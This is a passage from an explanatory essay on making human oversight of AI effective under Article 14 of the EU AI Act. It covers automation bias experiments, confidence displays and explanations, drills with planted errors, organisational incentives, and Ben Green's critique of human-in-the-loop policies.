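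The benefit depends on how well the overseer resolves the disagreements. Of the 30 disagreements, the system is right in 22.5, or 75%. If the overseer settles 85% of them correctly, the total rises from the system's 90 right answers to 93. If the overseer keeps every first answer, the total is only 75. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, people who had answered first mostly kept their own answers too often. All the participants in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* also answered first, and they still relied on the advice poorly.

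Overseers who decide before seeing the output can also catch errors they would never see if they only reviewed outputs. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research that divides automation bias errors into following wrong advice and missing problems the aid did not flag. A radiologist who opens only the scans a program has marked can't find a bleed in an unmarked one. Having radiologists read every scan first would solve this but use up most of the time the program was supposed to save. A less time-consuming compromise is to hide the program's output for a random sample of cases.

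Article 14 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera to a name. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although lawmakers can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. If each checker independently accepts 20% of wrong matches and 95% of right ones, both will accept 4% of wrong matches and about 90% of right ones. But if both believe the machine is nearly infallible, they will tend to accept the same wrong matches, and the second checker will add much less.

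### Questions, reasons and confidence figures

Another way to make people think is to have the AI ask them questions about its suggestion. Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, compared this with five other kinds of support. They gave 108 people 20 questions each about planning meals for someone with diabetes. Participants answered alone, then with the AI's suggestion, and then with one of the six kinds of support.

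The AI's suggestion alone improved people's judgement only slightly. They ended with a wrong answer in 46% of the cases where they had been right and the AI was wrong, and with the right answer in 42% of the cases where they had been wrong and the AI was right. They were thus about as willing to change their minds for bad advice as for good. Their accuracy rose from about 65% to 68%, while the AI alone was right 78% of the time.

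The questions from the AI did not significantly improve accuracy (p = .302), and the researchers think they may have lowered it by requiring too much effort. By the paper's own measure, the questions took more processing than any other interface. Showing the AI's confidence next to the person's own improved accuracy (p = .004) and was among the easiest to process. One type of explanation also helped (p = .018), but the paper is inconsistent about whether it was the written or the visual type, and the result would not be significant after correcting for testing six interfaces. With only 18 people per interface, the experiment can't rule out that better questions would help.

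Unlike a general warning, confidence figures vary from case to case, so an overseer can use them to decide which outputs to check, provided that the system is wrong more often when its confidence is low. If a system reports 95% confidence in every output, the figure doesn't help the overseer choose.

Written reasons also differ from case to case, but they can persuade people even when the answer is wrong. In *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), 95 people judged whether tutors had praised students effectively, with help from an AI that was right in 16 of every 20 cases. People went along with 71% of its wrong verdicts when it gave only a verdict, and 77% when it added written reasons.

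Judging by the accuracy figures, people also agreed with correct verdicts more often when given reasons, with the rate rising from about 83% to 86%. Sensitivity was therefore about 0.41 without reasons and 0.35 with them, so the reasons mainly made people more likely to accept verdicts. The reasons also raised the average time per case from about 6 seconds to 11, without significantly improving accuracy.

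Explanations help overseers more when they make the AI's output easier to check. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes research in which explanations raised people's trust in both right and wrong suggestions, while links to sources encouraged them to accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones. Checking a source takes time, but it lets the reader find out whether a statement is true, using information that the AI's own argument may not contain.

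### Support that follows the user's trust

*Adjust for Trust* tested an assistant that changed its behaviour with the user's trust, which users rated from 0 to 10 after each decision. The assistant added reasons in favour of its next recommendation when trust was low, and reasons why the recommendation might be wrong when trust was high. This reduced inappropriate reliance (over-reliance and under-reliance combined) by up to 38% and improved decision accuracy by up to 20%.

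The researchers also tried forced pauses, which are easier to implement than explanations. The pauses reduced over-reliance but not under-reliance. This makes sense because a pause gives a trusting user time to notice a problem but gives a distrustful user no new reason to accept the system's output.

This method is one of the few designed to correct both kinds of mistake, so it could help an overseer who grew up watching *The Terminator* as well as one who admires Data from *Star Trek*. But it has practical problems. The participants learned the right answer after every case, which kept their trust tied to the system's performance. Many overseers never learn the right answer. The participants also rated their trust 30 times in one sitting, which few professionals would tolerate for long. The researchers tried to infer trust from users' behaviour instead, but their estimates were not accurate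 enough.

It is also risky to have a system give more arguments for trusting it whenever someone doubts it, because the doubt may be justified. If a system has started to fail because the hospital bought a new scanner, the radiologist's falling trust is a useful warning, and the extra arguments could lead the radiologist to dismiss it.

### Drills and failure cases

Overseers of a good system get little practice in catching its errors, because they see so few. An organisation can give them practice by planting wrong outputs among real ones and telling them afterwards which they missed. Airport security software similarly inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags.

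Drills with planted errors could work in two ways. They remind people that the system can be wrong, which may only make them reject more outputs. They also teach people what its errors look like, which should make them better at telling wrong outputs from right ones. To distinguish these effects, a manager has to count the right outputs that overseers reject as well as the planted errors they catch, because someone who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

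The scores are also less precise than they look. An overseer who catches 14 of 20 planted errors has a catch rate of 70%, with a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Planted errors also make the system look worse than it is. With four planted errors in every 100 outputs, a system that is right 99% of the time appears to be right about 95% of the time, so overseers need to know the true figure. Planted errors must also be removed before anyone acts on them, which in a hospital means before they reach a patient.

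Drills could nevertheless solve a problem with enforcing Article 14. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that a single bad decision can rarely prove automation bias, and that the right answer is often unknown. Drills with planted errors produce a record of many decisions with known answers. That record would help less with questions of fairness, where people may disagree about the right answer.

Training on a system's own failures is more specific. In the earlier example of a program that reads 80 of 100 scans correctly but only 8 of the 20 blurred ones, a radiologist who is right on 60% of blurred scans could learn to override the program only on those. Correct decisions would rise from 80 to 84, with no change in how the radiologist treats clear scans or feels about AI in general.

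Experiencing a failure seems to work better than hearing that one is possible. In a 2008 experiment by Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey, 24 people supervised a simulated process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only been told that it could fail. But some of them still followed a wrong diagnosis.

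Collecting failure cases takes work. The provider usually has more data on where the system goes wrong, while the deployer knows how local conditions differ, so they need to cooperate. They also have to repeat the work after each update. Otherwise, a radiologist trained on last year's version might keep overriding the program on blurred scans that the new version reads better than any person.

### The stories an organisation controls

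Overseers encounter stories about machines every day in manuals, job titles and product claims. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, note that organisations can foster over-reliance when they treat AI systems as authoritative, because this signals that oversight is impossible or unnecessary. A frictionless interface can have the same effect.

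Some of these signals are easy to change. A radiologist's manual could say "Is there a bleed?" instead of "Confirm the AI's finding", which implies what the answer should be. The job title "AI approver" may also encourage reliance on the system in someone whose value lies in refusing to approve, though this is a guess. Product claims such as "autonomous" may suggest abilities that a system lacks, as they did for readers of the descriptions of Corion. Earlier experiments suggest, however, that a general claim changes opinions more easily than behaviour.

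The effort it takes to disagree may matter more than the words. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, and when they viewed AI more favourably. The second result is some of the most direct evidence that an overseer's general view of AI is connected with missing its errors. But the experiment did not assign people their attitudes, so some other trait of people who favour AI might explain the result.

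If an overseer can accept an output with one click but must fill in a six-box form to reject it, the organisation is encouraging acceptance, whatever its written policy. It could ask for a short reason in both cases, or in neither. Asking takes time and may produce only stock phrases, but not asking loses a record that could help the provider fix the system.

Training should also fit the people who receive it. In *AI Knows Best?*, experienced tutors often overrode correct verdicts, while people recruited online followed the AI more. When the AI gave only a verdict, the tutors accepted 66% of wrong verdicts and the online recruits accepted 76%. A warning about automation bias might help the recruits, but it could make the tutors reject even more correct verdicts.

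National habits may also matter. A trainer in Osaka could check whether staff read "I think" as real doubt or as politeness. In a group that tends to compromise with every adviser, as the Chinese students did in the rainfall task, exercises could include some advice that staff should ignore and some that they should follow fully. Indian overseers who blame themselves for a system's errors might benefit from a log that separates data-entry mistakes from system mistakes. These ideas are untested, and people within a country differ so much that a short test of the staff would be a better guide than their nationality.

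### Whether oversight excuses bad systems

Some critics think better training does not address the main problem. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. As a result, he argued, the policies legitimise flawed systems, because agencies and vendors can avoid responsibility for harm by pointing to the human in the loop. An expert quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* similarly complains that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea".

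The experiments give the first objection considerable support. In both *Engaging with AI* and *AI Knows Best?*, people working with the AI did worse than the AI alone. Even a skilled overseer can't make up for a bad system. Overseer B, who catches 80% of errors, misses 4 when the system makes 20 errors in 100 cases and 10 when it makes 50.

An overseer who checks one case at a time can't see some faults. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hypothetical hiring system whose provider promises that each group's selection rate will be at least 80% of the highest group's. If the system picks three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is only 75% of the men's. An overseer who read each application separately could approve all seven choices without noticing the shortfall. Even someone who saw the totals might reasonably consider them fair, since picking one more woman would have made the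 rates equal.

One reply to Green is that the AI Act doesn't let oversight replace other safeguards. Under Article 14, oversight is meant to protect against risks that remain after a system has met the Act's other requirements. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement also has no effect on whether a system counts as high-risk.

Laux and Ruschemeier identify a gap in this reply. A provider can decide for itself that certain systems pose no significant risk, for example because they are not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Such a system would not count as high-risk, so the duties in Article 14 would not apply, even though the system may still sway the person meant to review it.

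Another reply is that courts can disregard a human whose role is only nominal. In a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that a decision can count as automated under data protection law if it rests decisively on an automated score, even when a person has the formal power to decide otherwise. Meeting the AI Act's oversight duties would therefore not prevent a court from treating such a decision as automated.

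Green would instead require institutions to justify a system before they adopt it. An agency would have to explain why an algorithm is appropriate, show evidence that the proposed oversight works and submit both to public review. This would still allow human oversight where overseers can do the job, and it would favour measures that have passed testing over notices that merely mention a bias. Laux and Ruschemeier reach a similar position from the wording of Article 14, which requires oversight to be effective. They suggest that testing every oversight arrangement for automation bias could be the gold standard, but they doubt that legislators would require anything so expensive for all high-risk systems.
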